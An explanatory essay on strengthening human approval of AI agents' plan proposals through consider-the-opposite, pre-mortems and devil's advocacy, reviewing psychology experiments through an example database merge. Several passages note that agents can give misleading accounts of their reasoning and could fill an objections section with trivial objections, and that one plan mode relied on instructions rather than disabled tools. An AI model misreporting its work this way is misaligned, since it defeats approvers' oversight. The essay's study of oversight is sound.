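# Consider-the-opposite, pre-mortems and devil's advocacy as safeguards on AI plan proposals

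## What is being approved, and what the safeguards are

Consider-the-opposite, the pre-mortem and devil's advocacy are three ways of presenting the case against a plan to the people who decide on it. All three were developed for human decisions, long before AI systems wrote plans. Now a person often has to approve an AI system's plan before the system carries it out. That person is in much the same position as a committee considering a persuasive proposal, except that the AI system works faster than its reviewer and has usually read more of the files.

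### Language models, agents and plans

A large language model is a computer program that developers train on very large amounts of text so that it can write, translate or summarise text. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this training in stages. The model first learns general patterns from the data, for instance by learning to predict the next word in a sequence, and developers then refine it for particular uses. The model produces only text. It becomes an AI agent when developers build software around it, called scaffolding. The model writes a request, such as a database search, and the scaffolding runs the search and returns the result as text. The model then uses that result to write its next request, and the loop continues until the task is finished or something stops it.

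Bengio and colleagues define an agent as a system that can adaptively perform complex tasks, use tools and interact with its environment to pursue goals "with little to no human oversight". Such a system can act without anyone's permission, so if a person is to approve its actions, a developer has to build in a point where the software stops and waits.

Several agents that write software now have a "plan mode", in which the user reviews a plan before the agent changes anything. *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026) describes Google's version, in which the agent can search the user's code and read documentation but cannot modify the code. It asks about the user's goals before it proposes a strategy for review. The documentation for xAI's *Plan Mode* describes the same sequence and recommends the mode for unclear requirements and high-impact changes,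 not for obvious repairs. The result is a plan proposal, a course of action that an AI system sets out for a person to approve before it acts. The approver is the person who can accept, change or reject the proposal.

A typical proposal is short. The sample in Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, a lesson for software engineers, is for a web page where customers can look up the status of a claim. It lists the files that will change, the order of work, the risks, and the tests that will show the page works. The one risk listed is that another system accepts only fifty requests a second, and the plan already includes the remedy, which is to store results instead of requesting them each time. The sample gives no reason to doubt the plan as a whole and no other plan to compare it with.

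Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was once instructed to leave alternatives out of its plans. In *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, the programmer Ronacher (2025) found that its prompt at the time told the model to "include only your recommended approach, not all alternatives" and to keep the plan short enough to scan quickly. There is a sensible reason for this, since a plan is a poor safeguard if nobody finishes reading it. But it means engineers learn what was left out only if they ask. Anthropic does advise them to ask what the change could break, which step is the riskiest and what other options Claude decided against. An objections section would include the rejected alternatives and the strongest objections to the plan in the proposal itself, whether or not the approver thought to request them.

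### Merging two customer databases

Suppose that a company has bought a rival and now holds two customer databases, with many of the same people in both. It asks an agent to combine them. The agent looks through the records and puts this before the manager in charge of customer data:

> Merge the two databases tonight, while no staff are using them. Copy all records into one table, find the duplicates, delete them, and confirm in the morning that the ordering system still runs.

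With an objections section, the proposal would go on:

> I rejected the alternative of flagging the duplicates for staff to review by hand because it is slower. The strongest objection to the merge is that the matching rule treats different people at one address as the same person, so it would delete real customers' records.

The objection is serious because a married couple, three flatmates, or a mother and her grown-up daughter would each be reduced to a single customer overnight, and the rest of the household would lose their accounts. The agent's proposed morning check would not catch this, because the ordering system runs normally with customers missing.

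The manager can edit the plan instead of simply approving or rejecting it. According to Anthropic's *Best practices*, users of Claude Code can open the plan in a text editor and change it before the agent proceeds. LangChain, a software kit for building agents, offers the choices "approve, edit or reject" for single actions, according to the companion report to the *Singapore Consensus* on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). For the merge, editing is probably the best of the three. The manager could keep the overnight copy and replace the deletion with flags, or tell the agent to compare dates of birth as well as addresses.

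The same paper reports that a Singaporean government framework calls for human approval at significant checkpoints, triggered by high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits the user has set. Deleting customer records overnight is at least a high-stakes decision, and it is also irreversible unless somebody has kept a backup. The manager may also get no further chance to object. In Anthropic's auto mode, once the engineer approves the plan, Claude applies each change without asking again.

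An approval step also needs something to stop the agent from acting before the plan is approved. Ronacher expected plan mode to switch off the tools for changing files, but found them still available, with repeated instructions telling the model not to use them. Anthropic states in its lesson, whose sample plan is dated June 2026, that Claude cannot edit files until the engineer accepts the plan. The mechanism may have changed between the two accounts, or Anthropic may be using "cannot" to include being told not to. The difference matters for a merge that deletes records, because withholding permission would block the merge even if the model failed to follow its instructions.

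### How a bad plan gets through

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes, and to give that evidence more weight. Suppose the manager has been promising this merger to her colleagues for months. She opens ten pairs of records that the agent has marked as duplicates, picking ones where the names look familiar, finds the same name and telephone number in each pair, and stops there. This check could hardly have exposed the fault. To find it, she would have had to look for pairs where the addresses matched but the names did not.

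The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) defines automation bias, by contrast, as the tendency to rely on automated systems without sufficient scrutiny of their outputs. According to the report, this can happen when people overlook signs of an error or consider the system a better judge than themselves. A manager with no stake in the merger could fall into this. The agent has been through every record and she has not, so when someone from customer service remarks that whole families tend to register at one address, she assumes the agent has allowed for it.

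These two biases can occur together, but a remedy for one may not help with the other. Asking the manager to doubt her own opinion may help if she has wanted the merger all along, but it will help less if she has no opinion and is deferring to the agent's. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add anchoring, in which people agree more readily with an AI system's decision when they see it before forming their own. A plan proposal almost guarantees that order, because the approver usually starts from the agent's text. Mitchell and colleagues also list approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention after repeated requests for approval.

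Overreliance is accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Both terms describe what the approver does, whatever the cause. They apply to the example as follows.

| | The rule confuses people at one address | The rule tells them apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Manager approves the deletion** | Overreliance: real customers disappear | Sound approval |
| **Manager refuses it** | Sound refusal | Underreliance: staff review by hand what the agent had already matched correctly |

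The table is simpler than most real cases. "Right" and "wrong" fit a question with a known answer, such as whether two records belong to one person, but a plan is more often better or worse than some other plan. If the rule confused one household in fifty thousand, the company had a backup, and manual review would occupy four people for a month, the manager might reasonably accept the deletion despite its fault. She can only judge that if she knows what the alternative was and how much work it would have taken, which is why an objections section should include rejected alternatives as well as objections.

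### Who writes the objection and who acts on it

Consider-the-opposite is an instruction to think of reasons why one's current belief or choice could be wrong. Before deciding, the manager would write down why deleting the duplicates might be a mistake.

In a pre-mortem, people assume that a plan has already failed and explain why. The manager and some colleagues would imagine that it is the following week and customers are calling to ask where their accounts have gone, and each would write down what went wrong.

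A devil's advocate is someone assigned to argue against a proposal, whatever they believe. The company might assign an analyst to oppose the merge even if she thinks it is a good idea. This differs from authentic dissent, in which the person objecting believes the objection, as the colleague from customer service would if she thought the deletion would harm people.

The methods differ in who produces the objection, and that may not be the person who has to act on it. With consider-the-opposite, the manager does both. Nobody has to persuade her, but she can raise only what occurs to her, and if she doesn't know how the matching rule works, she may never think of its main defect. A colleague can supply the knowledge she lacks, but this adds a social difficulty, because the colleague has to speak up and the manager has to take the objection seriously.

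Another AI model can also write the objection. GitHub (2026) introduced Rubber Duck, an experimental reviewer for its coding agent Copilot CLI. The reviewer uses a model from a different AI family to assess the agent's plans and work. According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, the main agent can hand over its current plan, the reviewer looks for blind spots and design flaws, and Copilot considers the critique before continuing. This could well produce better plans, and if it found the fault in the matching rule, the customers would be safe before the manager read the plan. By itself, though, it does not check the approval, because the manager takes no part in the exchange. If Copilot considered the objection and wrongly dismissed it, she might never learn of it.

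The remaining candidate is the AI that wrote the plan. In some ways it is the best placed, since it has the matching rule in front of it and has already passed over at least one alternative, but it would be criticising its own work. Mitchell and colleagues warn that agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour, including reasoning that does not reflect what drove their actions. Even without misleading anyone about its reasoning, a proposing AI could fill the section with objections too minor to threaten the plan, for example that the merge might run past six in the morning.

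Results from the human methods may also fail to carry over to an objections section for a deeper reason. In all the human methods, somebody in the room has to think up the case against the plan, whereas an objections section gives it to the approver ready-made. If consider-the-opposite works because the effort of finding reasons makes a person less attached to her first opinion, then reading someone else's reasons may do very little. If it works because it brings up facts she had neglected, an AI that knows the matching rule could do better than the manager would alone. The psychological evidence is useful here mainly to the extent that it can distinguish between these two explanations.

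### What approval has to do

The European Union's AI Act requires that the people who oversee high-risk AI systems be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, as Bengio and colleagues note in the Singapore report. This gives overseers the power to refuse, but it doesn't ensure that they will use it. Mitchell and colleagues state that the presence of an overseer does not entail reliable oversight.

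Approval is a safeguard only to the extent that the approver would have refused a bad plan, a property called counterfactual sensitivity. Suppose two managers each approve a merge of customer records that uses a sound matching rule. The first read the rule and would have sent back a version that mixes up people who share an address, while the second would have approved either version. Both decisions were correct, and the records of them look identical. Anthropic recommends logging the plan, its revisions and the name of whoever accepted it, which helps establish afterwards who was responsible, but nobody can tell from such a log what that person would have done with a worse plan. Only the first manager's approval protects the customers. The second manager's may still give the company someone to hold to account, but it leaves the customers entirely dependent on the agent having got the plan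 right.

Fewer approvals would therefore not be enough to show that an objections section works. A manager who finds a serious-sounding objection under every proposal might refuse more of them, good and bad alike, and so rely on the AI too little instead of too much. She might also take the section's frankness as a sign of careful work and approve more. Or she might skip it, which is a real possibility given that, as Mitchell and colleagues argue, agents already produce more material than their overseers can meaningfully review. The section would need to change which plans people approve, so that the manager stops the merge that deletes real customers and still lets a sound one run overnight.

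## Asking one person to consider the opposite

Psychologists have mostly tested consider-the-opposite on smaller matters than a database merge, such as general-knowledge questions, the price of a used car or the likely winner of a basketball division. With small questions, researchers can change one thing at a time and sometimes know the right answer.

### How a first belief steers the search

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, divide answering a question into two stages. A person first searches her memory until she settles on an answer, then reviews the evidence to decide how sure she is. The search may start even-handed, but once she leans towards one answer, she looks for more reasons to hold it. In the review, she gives little weight to anything that contradicts it. By the end, almost everything she has in mind supports her answer, so she feels sure.

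The belief that starts this process can come from someone else. Chapman and Johnson (1999), in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*, argue that a suggested number makes people think of things that fit it. Someone who hears a low price for a bus trip may picture hard plastic seats and diesel fumes, or reclining seats and a sound system if the price is high. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, similarly argue that people asked whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks test whether it costs 40,000. This makes them think of Mercedes and BMWs, which they still have in mind when they make their own estimate.

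A plan proposal probably works on an approver in much the same way. A manager who reads "merge the two databases tonight" considers whether that would work, and thinks of the empty office and the customers who complain about getting every letter twice. She does not think of the families who share an address, even if she knows about them. When she has to say why the merge might be a mistake, she searches her memory again with a different question, and this time she may think of the families. Without being asked, she would have had no reason to search again, because the first search seemed complete.

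### Reasons for and against an answer

Koriat and colleagues asked 73 paid volunteers two-choice questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. The volunteers chose an answer and gave the probability, from 50 to 100 per cent, that it was right. They answered one set of questions in the ordinary way. For another set, they first had to write down every reason they could find for and against each answer and rate each reason's strength.

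In a second experiment, 200 volunteers first chose an answer. They then wrote the best reason for it, the best reason against it, or one of each, before saying how confident they were.

The researchers were mainly interested in calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated person is right about 70 per cent of the time when she says she is 70 per cent sure. The calibration error in the table below is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so zero is perfect. Each cell gives the result without written reasons, then the result with them.

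| What people wrote | Correct answers | Average confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reason for and against both answers | 62.9% → 66.9% | 72.0% → 69.7% | .022 → .005 |
| One reason supporting their answer | 62.4% → 62.2% | 72.2% → 71.6% | .020 → .018 |
| One reason against their answer | 63.8% → 65.3% | 71.3% → 70.4% | .015 → .009 |
| One reason of each kind | 64.5% → 64.6% | 71.2% → 70.3% | .012 → .006 |

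Writing a supporting reason changed almost nothing, presumably because people were already thinking of supporting reasons. Calibration improved significantly both when they wrote every reason and when they wrote only a reason against their answer. Effort alone is therefore not enough, since writing a supporting reason takes some effort too. But reasons against were evidently harder to find, since 11 of the 66 people who had to supply them wrote only or mostly supporting reasons instead.

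It is much less clear that people chose better answers, because none of the increases in correct answers was statistically significant. When people wrote down every reason, their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, down from 9.1, but 4.0 points of that 6.3-point drop came from a rise in correct answers that could have been chance. The fall in confidence was significant but small. Better calibration could still help an approver who doesn't think of a better plan. For example, a manager whose confidence drops from 95 per cent to 75 might ask for a backup before approving.

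Koriat and colleagues found no significant improvement among people who wrote one reason for their answer and one against it, nor in a further group of 44 who wrote a reason for each answer before choosing. The contrary reasons were often only qualifications of the supporting ones. This is a concern for anyone designing an objections section, because a proposal also presents the case for the plan beside the case against it. However, calibration error fell by .006 among people who wrote one reason of each kind, the same amount as among people who wrote only a reason against. Only the fall in the reason-against group was statistically significant, which is weak evidence that a supporting reason cancels out a contrary one.

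A less noticed result, which may matter more for approval, is that among people who wrote down every reason, confidence rose with the total strength of the reasons for the chosen answer (a correlation of .56) but was unrelated to the strength of the reasons against it (.00). People who had written down a strong objection were, on average, as confident as those who had written a weak one. Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to find contrary reasons lowers confidence on all questions, but that people still use the supporting reasons to decide how confident to be about a particular question.

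If approvers behave like this, the manager would become slightly warier of every plan but no better at telling the merge that deletes real customers from a sound one, which is what counterfactual sensitivity requires. The experiment's closest measure of this was how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. It doubled from .009 to .018 when people wrote every reason, but that increase was not significant either.

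### Why "be fair" does less

People have little at stake in their beliefs about the Sabines. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested the method on strongly held opinions and on impressions of other people, in two experiments with 150 participants altogether.

In the first, people with views on capital punishment read evidence about whether it deters murder. Confirmation bias can make mixed evidence leave such people more convinced of their views than before. The experimenters told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They told others to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had come out on the other side.

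The second experiment was about how people test an impression of someone's personality. People tend to do this the way the manager checked her ten pairs of duplicates. If a colleague seems outgoing, they ask her when she last enjoyed a party rather than when she last wanted to leave one.

In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced the bias more than being told to be fair did. One reason is probably that people who judge evidence unfairly don't know they are doing it. A supporter of the death penalty who picks apart a study that contradicts his view may find real faults in it and feel that he is only being rigorous. Telling him to be fair gives him nothing new to do, whereas imagining the opposite result makes him check whether he would have forgiven the same faults in a study that supported his view.

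Lord and colleagues also describe the fairness instruction as the more "demand-laden" of the two, meaning that it made the researchers' hopes more obvious to participants. It should therefore have worked better if participants were simply trying to please. Other attempts at exhortation have also done badly. According to Arkes and colleagues (1988), efforts to remove hindsight bias, the tendency to think that a known outcome was predictable all along, had generally failed, even when researchers explained the bias and urged people to avoid it. Mussweiler and colleagues point out that people can correct a judgment by willpower only if they know which way the bias runs and how large it is. They don't need to know either to list reasons against the judgment.

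A box on an approval form labelled "I have reviewed this plan carefully and objectively" is a fairness instruction, and there is little reason to expect it to help much. Changing what the proposal itself contains may work better. Lord and colleagues also led people to consider the opposite without telling them to, by giving them materials that made that possibility more noticeable. This method is the closest in the early work to an objections section, because the prompt was part of what people were reading. However, the experiments measured bias in how people handled evidence, so they cannot show that anyone reached a more accurate view of capital punishment.

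### Any plausible alternative

A plan usually has no obvious opposite, unlike a question with two answers. The manager could cancel the merge, flag the duplicates for staff, or merge the records of business customers first. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, proposed that considering any plausible alternative would be enough.

They started from the well-established finding that people who explain how something might happen come to think it more likely, even when they know it is hypothetical. In a 1977 experiment described by Hirt and Markman, participants read a psychiatric patient's case history and explained why the patient might later have committed suicide or done something else. Afterwards they thought the event they had explained was more probable. An approver who works out for herself how a plan will succeed may likewise come to think success more likely.

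The usual remedy was to have people explain the opposite outcome as well. Hirt and Markman varied this second outcome. *Activating a mental simulation mind-set through generation of alternatives* (Hirt, Kardes and Markman, 2004) summarises their second study, in which people first explained a win by one football team. Some then explained a win by the other team, while others explained the same team winning by a different margin. Both tasks reduced the bias. Hirt and Markman concluded that explaining a second outcome makes people realise that the event is less predictable than they had thought, and that they then consider further possibilities without prompting.

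Alternatively, people might simply have averaged the two outcomes they had explained, or become confused and chosen the middle of the scale. A researcher cannot tell these explanations apart when there are only two possible outcomes, so Hirt and Markman used events with several possible outcomes. If people average, someone who explains a large improvement in a pupil's marks and then no change should predict a modest improvement. If she is confused, she should choose the middle of the scale and report less confidence. Their evidence favoured neither explanation.

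The alternative had to be credible. In the third study, people first explained how the favourite would win a championship. Explaining a win by another serious contender then lowered their estimate of the favourite's chances, but explaining a win by a hopeless team did not. Credibility could therefore determine whether the rejected alternatives in an objections section affect the reader's judgment. "Flag the duplicates for staff to review" might lead the manager to wonder what else is possible. "Have staff retype both databases by hand" would be easy for an AI to write but would probably barely change her view.

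A lower estimate of the favoured outcome's likelihood is not always more accurate, because that outcome may really be the most likely one. Researchers generally count a consider-the-opposite task as a success when people who explain two outcomes give different judgments from people who explain one, but this difference doesn't show whose judgments are more accurate.

### A suggested price

Mussweiler and colleagues tested the method on experts at their workplaces. A researcher drove a ten-year-old Opel Kadett to 60 mechanics and dealers, all with more than five years in the trade, and asked whether a dent was worth repairing. He told some that he thought the car should sell for 2,800 marks and others that it should sell for 5,000. He then told half of the experts that a friend thought this price was too low or too high, respectively, and asked them what could be argued against the price. Finally,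 he asked each expert to value the car.

Experts who had not argued against the customer's figure valued the car at an average of 2,520 marks after the low suggestion and 3,563 after the high one, a gap of more than 1,000 marks even though the car was in front of them. Among experts who had argued against the figure, the averages were 2,783 and 3,130, so the gap was about two-thirds smaller.

In the study, experts relied less on the suggestion after arguing against it, but this did not always make their valuations more accurate. An independent expert had valued the car at 3,300 marks if sold to a dealer and 4,500 if bought from one. Arguing against the suggestion moved both averages closer to 3,300, but it moved the average of the experts who had heard the high figure further from 4,500. In a note, Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge the general risk that correcting for an influence that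 was never there can make an accurate judgment inaccurate.

Their second study makes this risk look larger. They asked 31 students to estimate political probabilities, such as Chancellor Kohl's chance of winning the next German election, after seeing a figure of 20 or 80 per cent that they believed to be random. Some then listed three arguments that he would win, some listed three that he would lose, and some listed none. Arguments that he would win raised the estimates and arguments that he would lose lowered them, by about the same amount whichever figure the students had seen. This conflicts with Koriat and colleagues' finding that supporting reasons have no effect, and with similar results from Chapman and Johnson. The sample was small, but if the result holds, asking someone to argue against a position makes her favour it less, whether or not it was right. The manager would then catch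 more bad merges partly by rejecting more merges overall, including good ones.

### Two objections or ten

A company that wanted a thorough review might ask its approvers for a long list of objections. *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) found that asking for a long list can have the opposite of the intended effect. The paper studied hindsight bias, for which the standard remedy is to think of ways things could have turned out differently.

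In their first experiment, 56 students read about a war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some did not learn who won. The others read that one side had won, were asked to list either two or ten ways the losing side could have won, and estimated the probability of that other result. The average estimate was 45 per cent among students asked to list two ways and 24 per cent among those asked to list ten.

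The second experiment had 79 students, including some who knew the result but listed nothing. This time, everyone estimated how likely the actual result would have seemed to them if they hadn't known it.

| What the students knew and listed | Probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|
| Did not know the result | 48% |
| Knew the result, listed nothing | 58% |
| Knew it, listed two ways it could have gone differently | 54% |
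| Knew it, had to list ten | 68% |

The students who had to list ten found the task hard, and in both experiments they listed fewer than ten on average. Sanna and colleagues argue that the students took this difficulty as evidence that there could not have been many ways for the Gurkhas to win. The paper also cites an earlier experiment with a similar result, in which participants who had to recall twelve occasions on which they had been assertive rated themselves as less assertive than those who had to recall six.

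Listing two reasons did not help much either. The drop from 58 to 54 per cent was not statistically significant. Hirt and colleagues later wrote that listing two examples had significantly reduced hindsight bias, but in the original paper, students who listed two did not differ reliably from those who had never learned the result or from those who had listed nothing.

The backfire need not contradict Koriat and colleagues, who got their best calibration by asking people for every reason they could find. Their volunteers had no quota. They gave about three reasons per question and stopped when they ran out. A person who has to find ten and gets stuck at seven can see that she has fallen short.

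How people explain the difficulty also matters. *Debiasing the hindsight bias* (Sanna and Schwarz, 2003) compared lists of four and twelve, and found that the long list increased the bias unless participants attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge. Conversely, *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias* (Sanna, Schwarz and Small, 2002) found that people who listed many reasons for the result that had occurred came to think it less likely. By the same logic, a company could try to make its manager doubt the merge by asking her for a dozen points in favour of it.

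This evidence comes from students judging past events, and much of it is from one group of researchers. Journals have since retracted several of Sanna's later papers, so support from other laboratories matters more than usual. Hirt and colleagues provide some, from students making forecasts. The students explained why the Portland Trail Blazers would win their basketball division. Some then named either two or eight rivals to the favourite in a different contest, which was a football championship or a vote for the best television comedy. Naming two rivals, the easier task, made forecasts about Portland less biased even though it had nothing to do with basketball, but only among people with a low need for structure, meaning those fairly comfortable with ambiguity.

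Suppose the approval form for the merge requires ten objections. The manager thinks of the shared addresses first, then of the missing backup, and by the sixth she is writing about the wording of the morning report. Because objections became hard to find, she may decide that little is wrong with the plan, although her first objection was enough to stop it. Ten objections are hard to find for almost any plan, so the difficulty is very weak evidence that this one is sound, even though faults are harder to find in a plan that has few of them. If she blames the difficulty on not knowing how the matching rule works, it may not make her more confident in the plan. An experienced database engineer would have less reason to blame ignorance, and could be misled more.

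Asking for two objections, with room to add more, is better than asking for many. Researchers in these experiments used two or four as the easy task and eight, ten or twelve as the hard one, and nobody located the number in between at which the effect reverses. Most plans, including good ones, have two faults, so finding two will not tell the manager whether her plan is good. She would still need to follow up the objections. The backfire also depends on the difficulty of finding objections herself, which she would not have if an AI wrote the list, however long it was.

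### Judges and business students

Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts*, tested a version of the method on judges at Swedish municipal courts. They sent the judges a short written case in which a witness to an assault had recently served two years for weapons offences. The judges had to say how far this counted against his credibility, and some first wrote reasons for and against counting it.

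Among the 239 professional judges who replied, 79 per cent of the 96 who wrote reasons considered the conviction irrelevant, compared with 76 per cent of the 143 who did not. None of those who wrote reasons thought it counted clearly or strongly against the witness, while seven of the others did. Zenker and colleagues estimate an 87 per cent probability that writing reasons reduced the judges' reliance on the conviction, which they call weak evidence at best. The 372 lay judges showed no sign of a benefit.

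This was a hard test of the technique in some respects. Most judges gave the conviction no weight to begin with, which left little bias to remove. They also wrote reasons on both sides, and Koriat and colleagues had found no significant improvement when people wrote one reason for each side. Since the case had no agreed right answer, even a clear shift would not have shown that the judges had become more accurate.

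The reviews and field studies are more encouraging, though the methods they support often involve more than a bare instruction. Roese and Vohs (2012), reviewing research on hindsight bias, conclude that encouraging people to consider other causal explanations can reduce it. Sellier and colleagues (2019) found that training against bias improved people's decisions in a later business case, apparently because they did less testing that could only confirm their first idea. That is closer to evidence of better decisions than anything in the older experiments. But the training consisted of games that gave players practice on several kinds of problem and personal feedback on their mistakes. A manager who reads "give two reasons why this plan could be wrong" at the top of an approval form gets no such practice or feedback.

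## Imagining that the plan has already failed

A manager who writes down two reasons why the merge could be wrong may still assume it will probably go well. A pre-mortem removes that assumption by starting from the premise that the plan has failed. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experienced people make decisions, developed the method and described it for managers in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007).

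### Klein's procedure

Once everyone knows the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. In the National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem*, a summary of the method from Klein's 2003 book *The Power of Intuition*, the leader looks into a crystal ball and sees a disaster so complete that the team members are no longer speaking to each other, but the ball doesn't show the cause. Klein has the leader declare failure because people who worry about a plan in the ordinary way still assume it will work, which limits what they look for without their noticing. Declaring failure also avoids an argument, since nobody has to prove that the plan could fail before saying how.

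Next, each person spends about three minutes alone, writing down every cause of the failure they can think of. Klein especially wants the ones they would normally keep to themselves because they seem impolitic. People bring different experience to a plan, and writing separately, before anyone has heard what the boss thinks, preserves those differences. Klein sets no quota, which is probably wise given the results for the students who had to list ten reasons.

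The team members then take turns reading out one cause each, starting with the project manager, until they have read everything on their lists. A facilitator writes the causes on a whiteboard. Starting with the manager presumably shows the others that they can criticise the plan without offending its owner, and taking turns means that quiet people have to speak. McDermott (2023) recalls attending a project meeting as a new graduate where Klein ran the exercise, and feeling that she had to say something insightful to show she belonged. A newcomer with that worry might well say nothing critical at most kickoff meetings, but in a pre-mortem she can show she belongs by finding a fault.

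Finally, the project manager looks through the list for ways to strengthen the plan. In the Weather Service's version, the team deals with the two or three most serious concerns immediately and holds another meeting about the rest. It reviews the list every three or four months to remind people what early trouble would look like. The first session lasts about an hour.

Klein gives the example of a project to supply software to military planners. One team member, who had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting, said in the pre-mortem that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The algorithm's developers already had a much faster shortcut, which they had been reluctant to mention. This is a success story chosen by the method's inventor, but it shows that he thinks the method is for giving people a reason to share knowledge they often already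 have.

### A pre-mortem on the merge

Suppose the manager in charge of customer data calls in four colleagues before she approves the agent's plan. She asks them to imagine that it is next Thursday, the merge was a disaster, and the managing director wants to know what happened. They spend three minutes writing down possible causes, then each reads out the first one they wrote.

> Manager: The merge ran past six in the morning, and nobody could take orders.
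>
> Customer service: Half of each household disappeared, because the agent treated everyone at one address as the same person.
>
> Database engineer: We had no copy of the old records, so we couldn't put anything back.
>
> Accounts: When a customer was in both databases, the agent kept the wrong credit limit.
>
> Marketing: People who had told one company to stop writing to them got letters again, because the merged record used the other company's settings.

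The cause of failure the manager suggests is the least useful, since it affects only the timetable and she would probably have thought of it on her own. The customer service colleague identifies the defect in the matching rule, and the engineer explains why the damage would be permanent. Either fact is worrying, and together they are enough to stop the deletion. The manager tells the agent to make a backup, copy the records overnight as planned, and flag the possible duplicates instead of deleting them. She asks accounts and marketing to settle their two questions before anyone acts on the flags.

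A colleague who had read the proposal might have told her about the households without a pre-mortem. In a pre-mortem, she asks him while the plan can still change, and his objection becomes an answer to her question. An agent can also run a pre-mortem on its own plan, but then the manager doesn't hear from her colleagues, who knew most of what mattered here.

This invented session went well because I gave the right people the right facts. Real ones may not go this well. A pre-mortem might produce more reasons the plan could fail, better reasons, lower confidence or a better plan, and none of these guarantees the next. For example, a team could list twenty far-fetched causes, feel uneasy, and leave the plan as it was.

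### More reasons

Klein's article cites only one piece of research, published in 1989 by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. They studied prospective hindsight, which means imagining that an event has already happened and then explaining it. According to Klein, they found that it "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

Collins points out in *The premortem* that Mitchell, Russo and Pennington's finding was about the number of reasons people gave. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30 per cent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good. Someone who would have thought of ten causes might think of thirteen, but the three extra ones could all be wrong.

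Klein's wording, or something like it, has spread widely. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a paper about helping clinic patients stop smoking, states that prospective hindsight improved "the accuracy of identifying future outcomes by 30%". Successive restatements have turned a count of reasons into a measure of correct reasons, and then into a measure of how well people predict the future.

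Prospective hindsight moves an event into the past and makes it certain, and the certainty seems to be what matters. Collins attributes the extra reasons to imagining the event "with certainty", and the researchers who later tested the pre-mortem on an epidemic plan also credited the certainty of failure, along with the focus on reasons for it. If that is right, the crystal ball and the date next Thursday are optional. Asking "This merge fails. Why?" might work about as well, but asking "Could this merge fail?" would lose the benefit.

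The pre-mortem's advantage in numbers also depends on the method it is compared with. Experiments at Michigan Technological University in 2017 compared it with asking people to describe the worst case. Among 72 people who assessed their group's plan for an engineering task, the number of reasons or solutions did not differ significantly between the two methods. Among 82 who assessed a complex and unfamiliar plan, the pre-mortem produced more reasons. The two methods drew out different kinds of reasons in both experiments.

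### Better reasons

The best evidence that pre-mortems improve the reasons themselves comes from Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan*, whose title refers to risks that are hard to predict and potentially catastrophic. In the experiment, as Collins describes it, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six. Each team learned either brainstorming or the pre-mortem, then had 45 minutes to find the risks in the same plan and recommend changes. The plan was to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact.

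A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which method had produced them. A risk counted as a quality risk if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility. The pre-mortem teams found significantly more of these. They also did better at finding the black swans. This second result is more convincing because the plan came from a real case, so the panel could check the teams' lists against risks that people had missed at the time. That comes much closer to testing whether people "correctly identify" risks than anything in the 1989 research.

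The experiment is still fairly small, since 101 people in teams of that size make between 17 and 25 teams. The participants were also experts, and a pre-mortem can only bring out what the people present know. Five managers who had never seen the matching rule might list many plausible causes and miss the one that mattered.

Pre-mortems may also push people towards a less useful kind of reason. Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2022), in *Problems with Premortems*, ran three studies and a pilot with 2,345 participants altogether. Participants predicted basketball play-offs (937 people) or fantasy football results (708), set themselves health goals (615), or, in the pilot, solved anagrams (85). After making a prediction or setting a goal, some did a pre-mortem. Across the studies, the comparison groups did one of three other things:

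- a "preparade", in which they imagined doing well and explained why
- a "preflection", in which they imagined the outcome without a prompt to make it good or bad
- nothing at all.

People who did a pre-mortem put more of the blame on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and less on their own skill or effort. The difference was clearest in comparison with people who had imagined doing well. Gandhi and colleagues call this a self-serving bias, and it could easily spoil a pre-mortem. If the manager decides that the merge failed because the power went out, she has a plausible cause but no reason to look at the matching rule.

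How far this applies to an approver is uncertain. The participants were explaining their own failures, while the manager would be explaining the failure of an agent's plan, and she might be happy to blame the agent. But if she has been promising the merger to her colleagues for months, the plan is partly hers, and she may prefer to blame the power cut. The leader could reduce the problem by asking for at least one cause that somebody in the room could have prevented.

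### Lower confidence

The most direct test of this effect is Veinott, Klein and Wiggins's *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (2010), in which 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu epidemic. The five conditions included a pre-mortem, listing the plan's pros and cons, listing only its cons, and critiquing it. Collins reports that the pre-mortem reduced confidence significantly more than the other methods, and about twice as much as either kind of list. The comparison with the cons-only list is the most informative, because both groups looked for faults but only the pre-mortem group assumed the plan had failed.

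The students then suggested solutions to the problems they had found, and their confidence rose again, most of all in the pre-mortem group. This rise could be warranted, since people should feel more confident after finding and repairing faults. It could also mean that writing down a remedy makes people feel better whether or not it would work. We can't tell from the confidence ratings which explanation is right.

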